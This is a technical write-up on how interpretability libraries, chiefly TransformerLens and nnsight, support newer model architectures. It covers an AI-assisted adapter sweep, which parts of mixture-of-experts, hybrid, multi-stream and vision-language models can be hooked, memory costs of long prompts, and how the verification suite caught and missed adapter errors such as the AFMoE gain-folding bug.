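When version 3.0 came out, Larson hoped to close the most visible gaps within three months. He was also building the tool that lets Anthropic's Claude draft adapters. The result was pull request 1542, titled "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep" after Claude Fable 5, the model credited as co-author. It contains more than 50 new adapters. Version 3.0 had launched with 48 architectures after more than a year of work, though that work included designing the system.

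The contributors worked partly from a ranked list of missing architectures. Qwen2.5-VL was second in its top tier and Qwen3-VL third, so the maintainers knew these models were important. Many other adapters in the sweep needed little new code. For example, NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 uses the same module names as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, so its adapter could inherit everything from the Qwen2-Audio adapter. An AI system can produce adapters like these quickly because it mainly has to recognise which existing architecture a new one resembles.

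The scan of 7 July counted what the library covered on the Hugging Face site:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models listed as supported | 13,252 | 15,585 |
| Architectures without support | 514 | 484 |

The number of listed models rose by 2,333, or almost 18 percent. The number of gaps fell by only 30. According to the commit notes, 49 architectures left the list, either because the sweep had covered them or because the library already did, and 19 new ones joined it:

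514 − 49 + 19 = 484

About two new architectures appeared on the list for every five that left it. The scan also came before the end of the sweep, since more than a dozen of the adapters follow it in the same pull request. TransformerLens was advertised as supporting more than 50 architecture families on 23 June and more than 140 by 4 September.

These totals are a poor measure of whether someone can open the newest popular models, partly because a family with many small models counts for more than an important one with few. The first adapter in the sweep covers 154 translation models from the University of Helsinki's language technology group. The adapter for MiniMax-M2, a very large recent Chinese model, covers four main versions. An auditor interested in what people are running this year would rather have support for those four than for the 154 translation models.

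Some of the models that gained support in the sweep were also several years old, including the original GPT, Facebook's Blenderbot chatbots and Google's Switch Transformers, a pioneering mixture-of-experts design. Researchers have good reasons to study these models, and supporting them makes the library more complete, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to study a model released last week.

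The list of gaps also gives every architecture equal weight. If the library added support for 483 obscure architectures but not for the most downloaded new model, the count would fall from 484 to 1, yet most people who run models locally might notice no difference. A better measure would weight each gap by recent downloads, or track a fixed set of prominent releases from the day each is published.

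Being on the list also doesn't guarantee that a model loads. The sweep uncovered a mistake with MPT, an older family whose class name is spelled either `MPTForCausalLM` or `MptForCausalLM`, depending on the model. The library recognised only the first spelling, so every model with the second failed to load, even though an adapter existed and the list already included MPT models. When contributors recorded the July scan, they had verified 1,109 of the 15,585 listed models, and they checked more before the sweep ended.

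The July scan came too early to count several newer architectures. Transformers supported GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, by 26 August, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.16.1*. The model mixes sparse and linear attention and changes the connections between layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* records that he added Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 to his collection of architecture diagrams on 29 August, along with explanations of new forms of attention and residual connections.

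The sweep shows that AI assistance can clear a backlog when much of the work resembles earlier work. How soon models like GLM-5.3-Flash get an adapter will indicate whether it also shortens the wait for new designs. Even if the code takes only a day to write, support could lag by weeks if a maintainer has to find the cause of looping text, or if nobody has a machine large enough to run the full model. This kind of checking caused the Gemma 4 delay at the end of June.

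### nnsight's record

nnsight doesn't need an adapter, so its record has fewer dated milestones. The documented cases show when someone reported using the library with a model, which may be long after it first worked.

gpt-oss offers the best comparison. Dumas had it working in nnterp, which runs on nnsight, before the end of 2025, so the lag was at most 148 days and possibly close to zero. On 28 January 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the features inside language models, announced that it was using nnsight for gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. A public website needs more than a researcher's test script does, since the code has to keep working for many users. The announcement is therefore good evidence that nnsight could handle these models in regular use.

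Tools built on nnsight can still be slow to support new models. Neuronpedia reported that circuit-tracer, a library that maps how features influence one another, had previously worked with only a few models. Its new version can use nnsight to run any Transformers model if the user supplies a short mapping. That version allowed Neuronpedia to offer Gemma 3 circuit tracing 322 days after the model's release on 12 March 2025. Part of this delay may have come from missing feature dictionaries, the sets of trained features that circuit tracing needs for each model.

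### Release-day support elsewhere

Software for running models often supports a new model on the day it is released. Hugging Face added support for gpt-oss in Transformers 4.55.0, released on 5 August 2025, the day the models came out. According to its documentation, TransformerLens added an adapter for gpt-oss at some point in the following 297 days.

In the pull request that added Gemma 3 to Transformers, a contributor updated the documentation "now that assets are live", meaning that Google's files had just gone online. A Hugging Face maintainer approved the change on 12 March 2025 (SemanticDiff, *Gemma3 #36658*, 2025). The code was therefore largely finished by the time outsiders could download the weights.

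A model's developer has a strong interest in this kind of preparation, because few people will adopt a model they can't run. It also has access to the architecture before anyone else. Serving engines such as vLLM, which run models fast for many users, often get the same early help. Hugging Face can also move quickly when a model arrives between regular releases. It added GLM-5.3-Flash in version 5.16.1, a small update that was otherwise mostly fixes. Two months later, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes*, it named version 5.22.0 after Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters.

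Interpretability libraries rarely get this head start. A volunteer can usually begin an adapter only once the model's code is public, and the developer loses few users if the adapter takes months. Gemma 2 is the closest to an exception. The person who added it to TransformerLens worked for the company that made the model, and its lag was among the shortest on record. If a developer contributed an adapter along with its code for Transformers, a researcher could open the model in TransformerLens on the day she downloads it. The contribution would often be small. For Ministral 3, it would have meant reusing an existing adapter.

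## Adapter code: what can be inspected in newer architectures

An adapter can load a model without making every part of it inspectable. TransformerLens can place hooks inside a component if the component consists of named modules or if the library recomputes its steps. Otherwise, the adapter runs the component using Hugging Face's code and hooks only its input and output. TransformerLens's commit notes call such components "opaque". A researcher can read and replace an opaque component's input and output but can't inspect the calculation in between.

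Newer architectures have more opaque components than GPT-2 or the early Llama models, often in the very parts that are new.

### Mixture-of-experts models

If x is the vector that enters the feed-forward part of a mixture-of-experts layer and S(x) is the set of experts the router picks for it, the output is

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the experts i in S(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. Some models add a shared expert, which processes every token. Qwen3.5-MoE has 256 experts in a layer, of which the router picks 8, plus a shared one. For any given token, 248 of the experts do nothing.

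An auditor would like to see each term of the sum separately, because a single expert might add the slant to the advice. Hugging Face's code for Mixtral and OLMoE, like its code for Qwen3-MoE, fuses all the experts in a layer into two large tensors. Each expert is a slice of each tensor, so it has no module of its own to hook. For OLMoE, TransformerLens lists the tensor shapes as 64 × 2m × d and 64 × d × m, where 64 is the number of experts, m the number of neurons in each and d the width of the residual stream.

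The router is hard to hook for a different reason: a standard hook is designed for components that return one tensor, as most do, but the router in Qwen3-VL-MoE returns three (the raw scores, the weights and the indices of the chosen experts). Its adapter therefore leaves the router unwrapped and runs the entire block with the original code. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, `MoEBridge`, the library's general wrapper for MoE layers, hooks the block's input and output, and also captures the router scores if the block returns them.

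The Llama 4 adapter follows the same plan but adds a hook for the router's scores and separate hooks for the shared expert. It also handles the Llama 4 layers that have an ordinary feed-forward block instead of experts. According to the documentation of 29 May 2026, the Qwen3-MoE adapter supported only models with experts in every layer.

Contributors also had to work around two details of Hugging Face's Llama 4 code. The code merges prompts and positions into one dimension, so eight prompts of 100 tokens become a list of 800 vectors. The adapter restores the original shape. The code also adds the routed experts' output directly into the memory that holds the shared expert's output. PyTorch doesn't allow this when a hook is tracking gradients there, so the adapter makes a copy first.

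Suppose these hooks return router weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two chosen experts, and a block output, shortened to two numbers, of (2, 2). The experts may have produced (4, 0) and (−1, 5), since 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 and 0.4 × 5 = 2, or both may have produced (2, 2). The hooks return the same values in either case, so the researcher knows which experts ran and how much weight each had, but not what each contributed.

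The researcher can compute the missing terms herself, because the model download includes the experts' parameters. She takes the parameter slices for expert i and applies them to the cached input x to get E_i(x). To remove that expert's contribution, she replaces the block's output with y − g_i(x)E_i(x). Each model family needs custom code because implementations differ. Llama 4, for instance, multiplies the expert's input by the router's weight, whereas the formula above multiplies its output.

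nnsight runs the same Hugging Face code, so it has no module for expert 17 either. It can read variables inside a forward function, which helps only if the batched calculation keeps each expert's result as a separate variable.

Changing the router's decision is harder than reading it. `MoEBridge` captures the scores after the block finishes, so an edit at that hook comes too late to affect the block's output. Some adapters avoid this problem. The one for FlexOlmo, an Allen Institute for AI model that merges separately trained experts, hooks the router itself, before the experts run.

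*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* describes a way to split a routing decision into contributions from individual parts of the model, and applies it to four models. Ignoring normalisation, the score for expert i is a dot product r_i · x, where r_i is a vector of trained parameters and x is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts. The score is therefore a sum of dot products, one for the embedding and one for each earlier part. The researcher could use this to check whether a token went to expert 17 because an attention layer had copied the developer's name to that position. She needs only the router's parameters and the cached outputs of earlier layers, and most adapters provide both.

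Attention heads can also be harder to inspect in these models. For ordinary Llama models, the library recomputes attention step by step and can hook the raw scores. The adapter leaves Llama 4's attention entirely to Hugging Face's code, which returns at most the final attention weights. It does this because Llama 4's attention combines an unusual position encoding, layers with no position encoding, and masks that divide the text into chunks.

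### Hybrid models

In ordinary attention, the model keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. To process a token, each head compares the token's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. A head's weights for all tokens form its attention pattern, a table with a row and a column for every token.

A recurrent or linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size state instead of making such a table. It updates the state at each token and computes its output from the updated state. By token 500, the state mixes information from all the tokens so far, and no value in the calculation records how much token 3 contributed to the output.

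Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* why developers accept this. The work of comparing all pairs of tokens grows with the square of the text's length, and the store of keys and values grows with every token, while a recurrent state stays the same size. The few remaining attention layers let the model look up individual tokens. According to Raschka's *gated attention*, Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer, so only 12 of its 48 layers have an attention pattern. A researcher who checked only attention patterns for the heads that move the developer's name would miss three quarters of the layers where this could happen.

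For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can compute a substitute. In slightly simplified form, each head updates its state H and computes its output y as

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + Δ_t x_t B_tᵀ

y_t = H_t C_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the head's input at token t, and a_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives. Δ_t scales what the layer writes, and D passes some of the current input straight through. B_t and C_t are vectors computed from the text, with roles similar to a key and a query. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

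y_i = Σ M_ij Δ_j x_j + D x_i, summed over all j up to i

M_ij = (C_i · B_j) × a_{j+1} × … × a_i

M is the "effective attention" that the adapter reconstructs. Its entry for tokens i and j depends on how well the two tokens match and how much the state has faded between them. If a is 0.9 at every step, a token 10 places back keeps about 35 percent of its strength, and a token 50 places back keeps about 0.5 percent.

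The researcher can plot M like an attention pattern, but its entries aren't normalised, so they can be negative and its rows don't add up to 1. By default the function leaves out Δ, which she has to switch on to reproduce the layer's output exactly. Most importantly, the model never computes M, so she can't test a hypothesis by editing an entry and continuing the run. She has to change something the layer does compute, such as its input projections, which have hooks.

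Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next can be inspected in more detail. TransformerLens recomputes them, and its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module* lists hooks for the queries, keys and values, for how strongly each token writes to the state, for how quickly the state fades and for the result of the recurrence. In an ordinary attention layer, `hook_q` returns the query straight after its projection, but here it returns the query after a further short convolution. The equivalent of the ordinary hook is `hook_q_pre_conv`.

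These layers also have an effective attention matrix, but it is only approximate. According to the documentation, the fast version of the code rescales queries and keys to a standard length after the points where the hooks read them. The documented formula also omits the correction that gives the delta rule its name, in which the layer subtracts what the state already holds for a key before a token writes its value. If a prompt first names one product as the cheapest and later corrects this to another, the second statement may overwrite the first in the state, while the matrix still shows a large influence from the first.

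Fewer hooks work during generation, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. At a Gated DeltaNet layer, only the input and output hooks work. In the Mamba adapters, the convolution hook fails because Hugging Face's code reads the convolution's weights directly and skips the module. A researcher can still read the internal values for a finished answer by running the prompt and answer together as one input, but she can't use this method to change those values during generation.

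Two models with the same type of layer can differ in what researchers can inspect. The Allen Institute's OLMo Hybrid also uses Gated DeltaNet, but stores the short convolutions for queries, keys and values separately. The library's recomputation doesn't work with this layout, so the adapter treats the layer as opaque. Both adapters could be described as supporting Gated DeltaNet, but only Qwen's lets researchers see what each token writes to the state.

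Version 3.0 included Mamba, as Larson announced. On 23 June 2026, TransformerLens still labelled its Mamba support "experimental", and its benchmark suite skipped state-space models because it could only test models built like transformers. The 4 September copy of the project page keeps the label, but the suite now covers both versions of Mamba, Qwen's Gated DeltaNet models, and hybrids from NVIDIA and IBM. The support is therefore better tested than the label suggests, but the gaps during generation remain.

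### Models with several residual streams

Nearly all interpretability code is written for models with one residual stream, with one vector per token between layers. Google's Gemma 3n has four. Each layer applies attention and the feed-forward block to one of them, the active stream, and uses the result to update all four.

Gemma 3n has four residual streams, and the adapter exposes them in two ways. According to TransformerLens's documentation of its components, `hook_in` and `hook_out` return all four streams stacked together, while the older names `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` return only the active one, in the usual shape. Existing analysis code will therefore run on Gemma 3n unchanged, and if it replaces the active stream, the adapter writes the new version back into the stack.

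This convenience can mislead a researcher who uses activation patching. Suppose she copies the active stream from a prompt without the developer's name into a prompt that includes it, and the recommendation stays the same. She might conclude that the layer doesn't carry the name. But the other three streams still come from the prompt with the name, and later layers may get the name from them. To rule this out, she has to replace all four streams.

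The same choice applies to training a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Using only the active stream keeps the input vectors at their usual length but leaves out the other three streams, while using all four quadruples the vector length and increases the compute needed for training.

TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n` module covers only the text part of Gemma 3n. The image and audio encoders are present but have no hooks. GLM-5.3-Flash and Tencent's Hy4 preview also change how layers connect, so they may need a similar convention for what the familiar hook names return. Contributors have to decide this for each new scheme, which takes more thought than listing module paths.

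### Images and sound

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector converts these vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream. The language model then processes them in the same sequence as the text, at positions reserved for the image.

Suppose the consumer researcher shows a model a photo of two products, one with the logo of the model's developer. She wants to know where in the model the logo is recognised and whether recognising it affects which product the model recommends.

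How much she can inspect depends on the encoder. The adapters for LLaVA and Gemma 3 have wrappers designed for their encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, with hooks for attention, the feed-forward block and the residual stream in every layer. She can therefore follow the logo through the encoder much as she would follow a word through the language model. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL adapters also let her inspect their encoders layer by layer.

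The adapters for Llama 4, Mistral Small 3.1 and GLM-4V don't expose the internals of the image encoder. Mistral's encoder uses two-dimensional positions and a form of attention that no existing wrapper supports, so a contributor would have had to write a new one. A researcher can still compare the encoder's outputs for a photo with and without a logo, swap one output for the other, and see whether the model's advice changes. She can show that the logo affects the advice, but she can't find the part of the encoder that detects it.

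Qwen3-VL has a further route for images, called DeepStack. It takes features from several early layers of the encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the language model, at the image's positions:

x_l′ = x_l + f_l

where x_l is the residual stream after layer l and f_l is the matching set of image features. The adapter gives each f_l a hook at its source, the module in the encoder that produces it. The addition is a line of code in the loop that runs the language model's layers, so it has no module and no hook.

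This gap is easy to work around. The researcher can switch off one DeepStack connection by setting f_l to zero at its source. The image still reaches the language model by the main route, so she can test the two routes separately. The hidden addition is a bigger problem for code that assumes a layer's input equals the previous layer's output. In Qwen3-VL the two can differ by f_l, so a calculation that attributes every change in the residual stream to attention or a feed-forward block will be wrong at the image's positions.

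Attention in the language model also becomes harder to inspect. Qwen's vision-language models encode a token's position in time, height and width in different parts of its queries and keys. The library's usual way of recomputing attention works for text but would give wrong results for images, so the adapters use Hugging Face's attention code instead.

Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, turns each image into about 4,000 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These tokens go through the same layers as text, so researchers can use the same hooks for both. The adapter doesn't give access to the component that creates the image tokens.

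The Qwen2-Audio adapter has the same general layout, with an audio encoder, a projector and a language model. The adapter for Z.ai's GLM-ASR-Nano reuses it.

### Long context

A model can be fully open to hooks and still be hard to inspect if the prompt is long, because the activations don't fit in memory. Consider a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the length of a long book, in a model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. At 2 bytes per number, the residual stream at one layer takes

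131,072 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 1 GiB

and 48 layers take 48 GiB. An attention pattern has an entry for every pair of tokens, so for a single head it takes

131,072 × 131,072 × 2 bytes = 32 GiB

The table compares these with some smaller selections, for a model with 48 attention layers of 32 heads each.

| What the researcher stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 1 GiB |
| Residual stream, all 48 layers | 48 GiB |
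| Residual stream, all layers, last 1,024 tokens only | 384 MiB |
| Attention pattern, one head | 32 GiB |
| Attention patterns, all 32 heads of one layer | 1 TiB |
| Attention from the last token only, all heads and layers | 384 MiB |

These figures exclude the model's weights, and they double if she keeps TransformerLens's default of loading models at 4 bytes per number.

The 1 TiB figure can apply even to a researcher who never asks for attention patterns. In PyTorch, "eager" attention writes the full table of scores to memory, turns it into weights and applies them to the values. Faster methods work through the table in small blocks and keep only the final result, so they never store the full pattern. TransformerLens forces eager attention when it loads a model, so that hooks can capture scores and patterns. Each attention layer therefore builds its full table, even if the library discards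 it before the next layer starts.

TransformerLens lets the researcher hook selected points, by name or with a filter, and her hook function can keep just the last 1,024 tokens. That shrinks the stored residual stream from 48 GiB to 384 MiB, but eager attention still needs memory for the table while the model runs.

A researcher who wants to read the residual stream over a very long prompt is better off with nnsight or plain PyTorch hooks, which can leave the fast attention implementation in place. She can then store whichever layers and positions she needs.

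If she does need attention, she may not need all of it. To find out which parts of a long document the model used for its recommendation, she only has to know where the token at the end attended. She can save that token's query and all the keys, then compute one row of the pattern:

weights = softmax(q · k_j / √h), over all earlier tokens j

where h is the length of a query. Some models scale or cap the scores differently, and she would have to copy that too. In a model with 8 sets of keys per layer, each 128 numbers long, the keys for one layer take 256 MiB. One row for one head adds only 256 KiB.

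Inspecting attention on long texts can still take a lot of memory, even in architectures designed for them. In Gemma 3, about 85 percent of the layers use local attention, in which each token can attend only to a window of recent ones. With a window of 1,024 tokens, at most 256 MiB of a head's 32 GiB table would contain anything useful, but eager attention still builds the whole table. In a hybrid such as Qwen3-Next, only the 12 attention layers build these tables, but the effective attention matrix for a recurrent layer has the same problem because it also has an entry for every pair of tokens. TransformerLens advises using the Mamba-2 version of this matrix on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. At 2,048 tokens and 2 bytes per entry, one head's matrix takes 8 MiB.

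If the behaviour also occurs in a shorter excerpt, the researcher can study the excerpt with every hook available. If the behaviour appears only after 100,000 tokens, she has to rely on selected activations or spread the model and its attention tables over many GPUs.

### Access by kind of model

The table shows what TransformerLens adapters offer at the first four levels of support. "Yes" at level 1 means an adapter can load the model. Separate testing is needed to check whether its outputs match at full size.

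| Kind of model | Level 1: load | Level 2: read | Level 3: change | Level 4: heads or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts (Llama 4, Qwen3.5-MoE) | Yes | Residual stream, expert block's input and output, router scores | Residual stream and the block's output; editing captured router scores usually has no effect | Single experts only by recomputing them from the weights; Llama 4's shared expert has hooks |
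| Hybrid (Qwen3.5, Qwen3-Next) | Yes | Residual stream; inside recurrent layers, only while processing a prompt | Same points, with the same limit | Attention layers yes; recurrent layers through an approximate matrix |
| Several residual streams (Gemma 3n) | Text part only | All four streams | All four streams, or just the active one | Partly; Hugging Face's code computes attention |
| Vision-language (Qwen3-VL, Llama 4) | Yes | Text stream and image features; inside the image encoder in Qwen3-VL but not Llama 4 | Same points; DeepStack features at their source | Partly; attention in the language model stays in Hugging Face's code |
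| Any attention model at 131,072 tokens | Yes, but eager attention may exhaust memory during a run | Selected layers and positions, preferably with nnsight or plain hooks | Same selection | Single rows of a pattern, or full patterns on short excerpts |

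## Verification tests: whether the instrumented model matches the original

TransformerLens has a test suite, `verify_models`, to catch adapters that load a model but compute something different from the original. The suite compares an adapted model with reference models and records a score for each phase of testing.

TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark` module lists seven phases. Some use the weights as the developer published them, while others use processed weights, which the library has rewritten to make them easier to analyse.

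| Phase | What the suite tests | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components and outputs, with the published weights | Hugging Face's model |
| 2 | Outputs, hooks, stored activations and gradients, with the published weights | HookedTransformer, if available |
| 3 | The same as phase 2, with processed weights | HookedTransformer with the same processing, if available |
| 4 | Quality of the generated text | GPT-2 Medium, which scores the text |
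| 5 | Each weight-processing step alone (optional) | As in phase 3 |
| 6 | Combinations of those steps (optional) | As in phase 3 |
| 7 | Image input, for models that accept it | Varies by test |

The component test gives the same input to a part of the adapted model and to its counterpart in Hugging Face's code, then compares their outputs. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs module* sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.0001. Under PyTorch's usual rule, which multiplies the relative tolerance by the reference value and adds the absolute tolerance, an output of 5 may differ by up to 0.0006. Testing the parts separately helps a contributor find a mistake, while comparing full outputs can also reveal that correct parts are connected incorrectly.

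Phase 4 uses GPT-2 Medium to estimate how predictable the generated text is, so a model can match its original perfectly and still get a low score. Meta's translation model M2M100 scored 38.6 although it generated exactly the same tokens as Hugging Face's copy. According to TransformerLens's commit notes, the test hadn't specified a target language. Microsoft's Florence-2, which describes images, scored 0 because it stops immediately when given ordinary text. The test also covers only English, according to TransformerLens's *TransformerBridge Models*.

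Generating text is still worthwhile because it can reveal mistakes in how the library prepares a prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL, TransformerLens at first began each prompt with an end-of-turn marker, and the 3-billion-parameter model generated no text until contributors fixed this. If both copies had received the same faulty prompt, their outputs would have matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

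Image tests can reveal problems that text tests miss. The instrumented version of IBM's granite-docling, a small document-reading model, matched the original exactly on text but crashed on images. One of the library's normalisation wrappers returned the right numbers in a memory layout that the next component couldn't use.

### What a score of 100 covers

Outside phase 4, a score of 100 means the model passed every check that ran. MPT, for example, scored 92.3 in phase 2, which matches 12 passes out of 13. It did not pass a check on whether certain hooks work, because it combines queries, keys and values in one matrix.

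The suite's component test skips image and audio encoders and some routers because its artificial inputs don't suit them, so the score may not cover every part of a model. Opaque components match almost automatically because they run Hugging Face's own code. Llama 4's attention is one such component, so it can contribute to a perfect score even though a researcher can't see inside it.

A hook can have the wrong name even when the model's outputs match the original's. For example, an adapter could return the residual stream from before attention at a hook labelled "after attention" without changing the model's predictions. HookedTransformer provides an independent check on such labels, but it never supported most of the newer architectures.

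Contributors can exclude an architecture from some phases. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026), adapters go through phases 1 to 4 by default, but an adapter with an empty phase list skips the suite and relies on separate tests. The VaultGemma adapter leaves out phase 3 because the model's scores shifted by 9.6 in the mode that imitates HookedTransformer, even with every weight-processing step switched off. A researcher who sees 100 in phases 1 and 2 could miss that phase 3 was not run.

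Even a recorded score can come from an incomplete test. Z.ai's GLM models scored 100 in phase 3, but the function that processes their weights crashed. For the code model StarCoder2, the same function ran but changed the log probabilities by 0.0322, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.03. After a code review raised concerns, contributors confirmed both errors by calling the function directly.

The suite had missed these errors because the July sweep ran without HookedTransformer as a reference. According to the commit notes, this setting disabled the only tests that process the weights and then compare outputs and loss. The phase 3 score of 100 covered only the remaining checks. After the fix, StarCoder2's difference fell to about 0.0000005.

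### Coverage and the limit on model size

By the July scan, contributors had verified about 7 percent of the listed models (1,109 of 15,585). Most of the rest have not been tested.

This figure probably understates how much of the adapter code contributors have tested, since thousands of fine-tuned models share an architecture, and therefore adapter code, with a verified model. But different weights can expose different mistakes in the same code, so the instrumented version of an untested model may still not match the original, even if its adapter has been tested on another model.

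Contributors chose the next models to test by number of downloads, considering only models with up to about 10 billion parameters. They tried 67 and verified 46 for the first time. Five took too long, and about ten multimodal models passed the text phases but still needed the image tests.

The limit comes from running the tests on a CPU at full precision. Each parameter takes 4 bytes, so the weights need

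10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 GB

before the computer stores any activations or a second copy for comparison. ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS would need 144 GB, and MiniMax-M2, with more than 100 billion parameters, would need over 400 GB. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't help here, because the computer has to keep every expert available.

The suite can also load models at half precision, which halves the memory they need. But bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding errors can exceed a tolerance of 0.0001. A contributor would then have to work out whether a mismatch came from rounding or from a mistake in the adapter.

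A CPU can be a poor test environment even for a smaller model. Tests of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo Hybrid timed out because the model's recurrent layers use slow, general-purpose code on a CPU. GIDD, a model that generates text by gradually removing noise, sometimes produced invalid numbers on a CPU even in its developers' own code. TransformerLens reproduced these failures exactly, so the outputs matched, but this is little evidence of how well they would match on a GPU, where GIDD's developers intend people to run it.

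Contributors checked the adapters for MiniMax-M2, Llama 4, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.7-Flash only on tiny substitute models, because even the smallest official version of each was too large to test.

### Tests on tiny random models

A tiny model has the same code and module names as the full one, but fewer layers, shorter vectors and random weights. Such a model is enough to test an unusual layout. Poolside's coding model Laguna, for example, has different numbers of attention heads in different layers. The contributors built a tiny version whose layers had 4, 8, 4 and 8 heads, and its outputs exactly matched those of the original code.

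A tiny Seed-OSS model exposed an error that also affected other architectures. Many models use dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and should be off during normal use. TransformerLens's attention wrappers stayed in training mode, so a model with nonzero dropout could give different results each time it ran the same prompt. Nobody had noticed because most models have dropout set to zero, but the tiny Seed-OSS model had it set to 10 percent.

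Sometimes the tiny model is faulty. The Llama 4 version that the contributors downloaded had no usable expert weights, and Hugging Face's code produced invalid numbers with it. After they filled in the missing weights with random values, the adapter scored 100 in phases 1 to 3. No public tiny version of GLM-4V included the final matrix that produces the model's output scores, so Hugging Face's code generated a new one on every load. Loading the original model twice therefore gave different outputs until the contributors made the matrix the same on every load.

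Random weights also make generated text hard to compare. In a tiny version of IBM's Bamba, the scores of the two most likely tokens at one position were 0.0027 apart. Hugging Face's code gave results that differed by up to 0.019 depending on whether it reused stored values from earlier tokens, enough to change which token ranked first. A trained model is usually more confident, so a difference this small would change its text less often.

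The most serious problem is that some of an untrained model's starting parameter values may be too simple to reveal a mistake. This happened with Arcee's AFMoE architecture.

### AFMoE: an error that appeared only after training

The tiny AFMoE model scored 100 in phases 1, 2 and 3. When contributors tested Arcee's Trinity-Nano-Preview, a real model with 6 billion parameters, it passed phases 1, 2 and 4. But after weight processing, its loss was 10.87 instead of 2.34, and some scores were off by as much as 30.1.

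Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 2.34 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 10. The processed copy's loss of 10.87 means a typical probability of about 1 in 53,000, so the copy was useless for studying the real model.

The error occurred in a step called folding. Before a vector enters attention or a feed-forward block, most models normalise it: they divide it by its overall size and multiply each entry by a trained number, its gain. If x is the vector after the division, g the vector of gains and W the matrix that reads the result, then

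W(g * x) = (W diag(g))x

where * multiplies entry by entry and diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The library can therefore multiply the gains into W once and set the stored gains to 1. The predictions stay the same, but the matrix now shows the full effect of each input, which makes it easier to interpret.

For an input x = (3, 4), gains g = (2, 0.5) and a single-row matrix W = (1, 2), applying the gains first gives (6, 2), and multiplying by W then gives 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. Folding the gains into W changes it to (2, 1), and applying this new matrix directly to x also gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10.

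This doesn't work for a gain that comes after attention. Suppose the residual stream is r = (5, 0) and the normalised attention output is x = (3, 4), with the same gains. The model adds g * x = (6, 2) to r and gets (11, 2). Leaving out the next layer's own normalisation, W reads this as 11 + 2 × 2 = 15. With the gains folded into W, the library would compute

2 × (5 + 3) + 1 × (0 + 4) = 20

because the folded matrix also multiplies r by the gains. Moving the gains back into attention's last matrix fails too, since the normalisation would then divide by a different size.

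AFMoE has normalisations both before and after its main parts. Hugging Face's *modeling afmoe* contains the code for a layer, which amounts to

h′ = h + norm₂(attention(norm₁(h)))

h″ = h′ + norm₄(feedforward(norm₃(h′)))

The commit notes attribute the error to norm₂ and norm₄, which scale the attention and feed-forward outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream. But the library folded `ln1` and `ln2`, its names for norm₁ and norm₃. These come before attention and the feed-forward block, so their gains can be folded exactly if every matrix applied to their outputs gets the same correction. Attention then produces the same output as before, so the input to norm₂ doesn't change.

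Hugging Face's code suggests a more likely cause. In AFMoE, norm₁ feeds the three matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and a fourth that produces a gate controlling how much of attention's output gets through. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, the library collects only the query, key and value matrices from attention for folding. If it folds the gains into those three and sets the stored gains to 1, the gate receives the wrong input.

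With the numbers above, the gate should receive (6, 2) but would receive (3, 4). If the gate matrix has the single row (1, −1), it produces 6 − 2 = 4 in the original and 3 − 4 = −1 in the processed copy. AFMoE converts these values to fractions with a sigmoid, so the gate lets through 98 percent of the output in the original and 27 percent in the processed copy.

The same mistake could occur at norm₃, which feeds the router and all the experts. Without the correction, the router may send tokens to the wrong experts. This explanation fits the code better than the one in the commit notes, but the maintainers haven't confirmed it.

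The tiny model passed because every gain in AFMoE starts at 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Folding therefore has no effect in an untrained model, even if the library folds the wrong gains or forgets one of the matrices. Testing a tiny model with random gains, say between 0.5 and 2, would probably have exposed the error without the need for a 6-billion-parameter model.

The maintainers switched off folding for AFMoE and added a test to keep it off. This is safe, but if the gate and the router caused the error, folding could work for AFMoE once the library corrects every matrix that the gains affect.

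### Position encoding in ERNIE 4.5 and Llama 3.1

A test on a small real model was enough to reveal an error with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Like Llama, ERNIE 4.5 uses rotary position encoding, which pairs the entries of each query and key and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position.

For a vector with entries (a, b, c, d), Llama rotates a with c and b with d, while ERNIE rotates a with b and c with d. TransformerLens recomputed ERNIE's attention with Llama's pairs, which shifted the model's token scores by up to 13.6, enough to change a token's odds by a factor of about 800,000.

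All the vectors had the right length, so nothing crashed, but the comparison with Hugging Face showed the difference. The contributors added ERNIE's way of forming pairs. The 0.3-billion-parameter version then scored 100 in phases 1 to 3, and the GLM adapter reused the new code.

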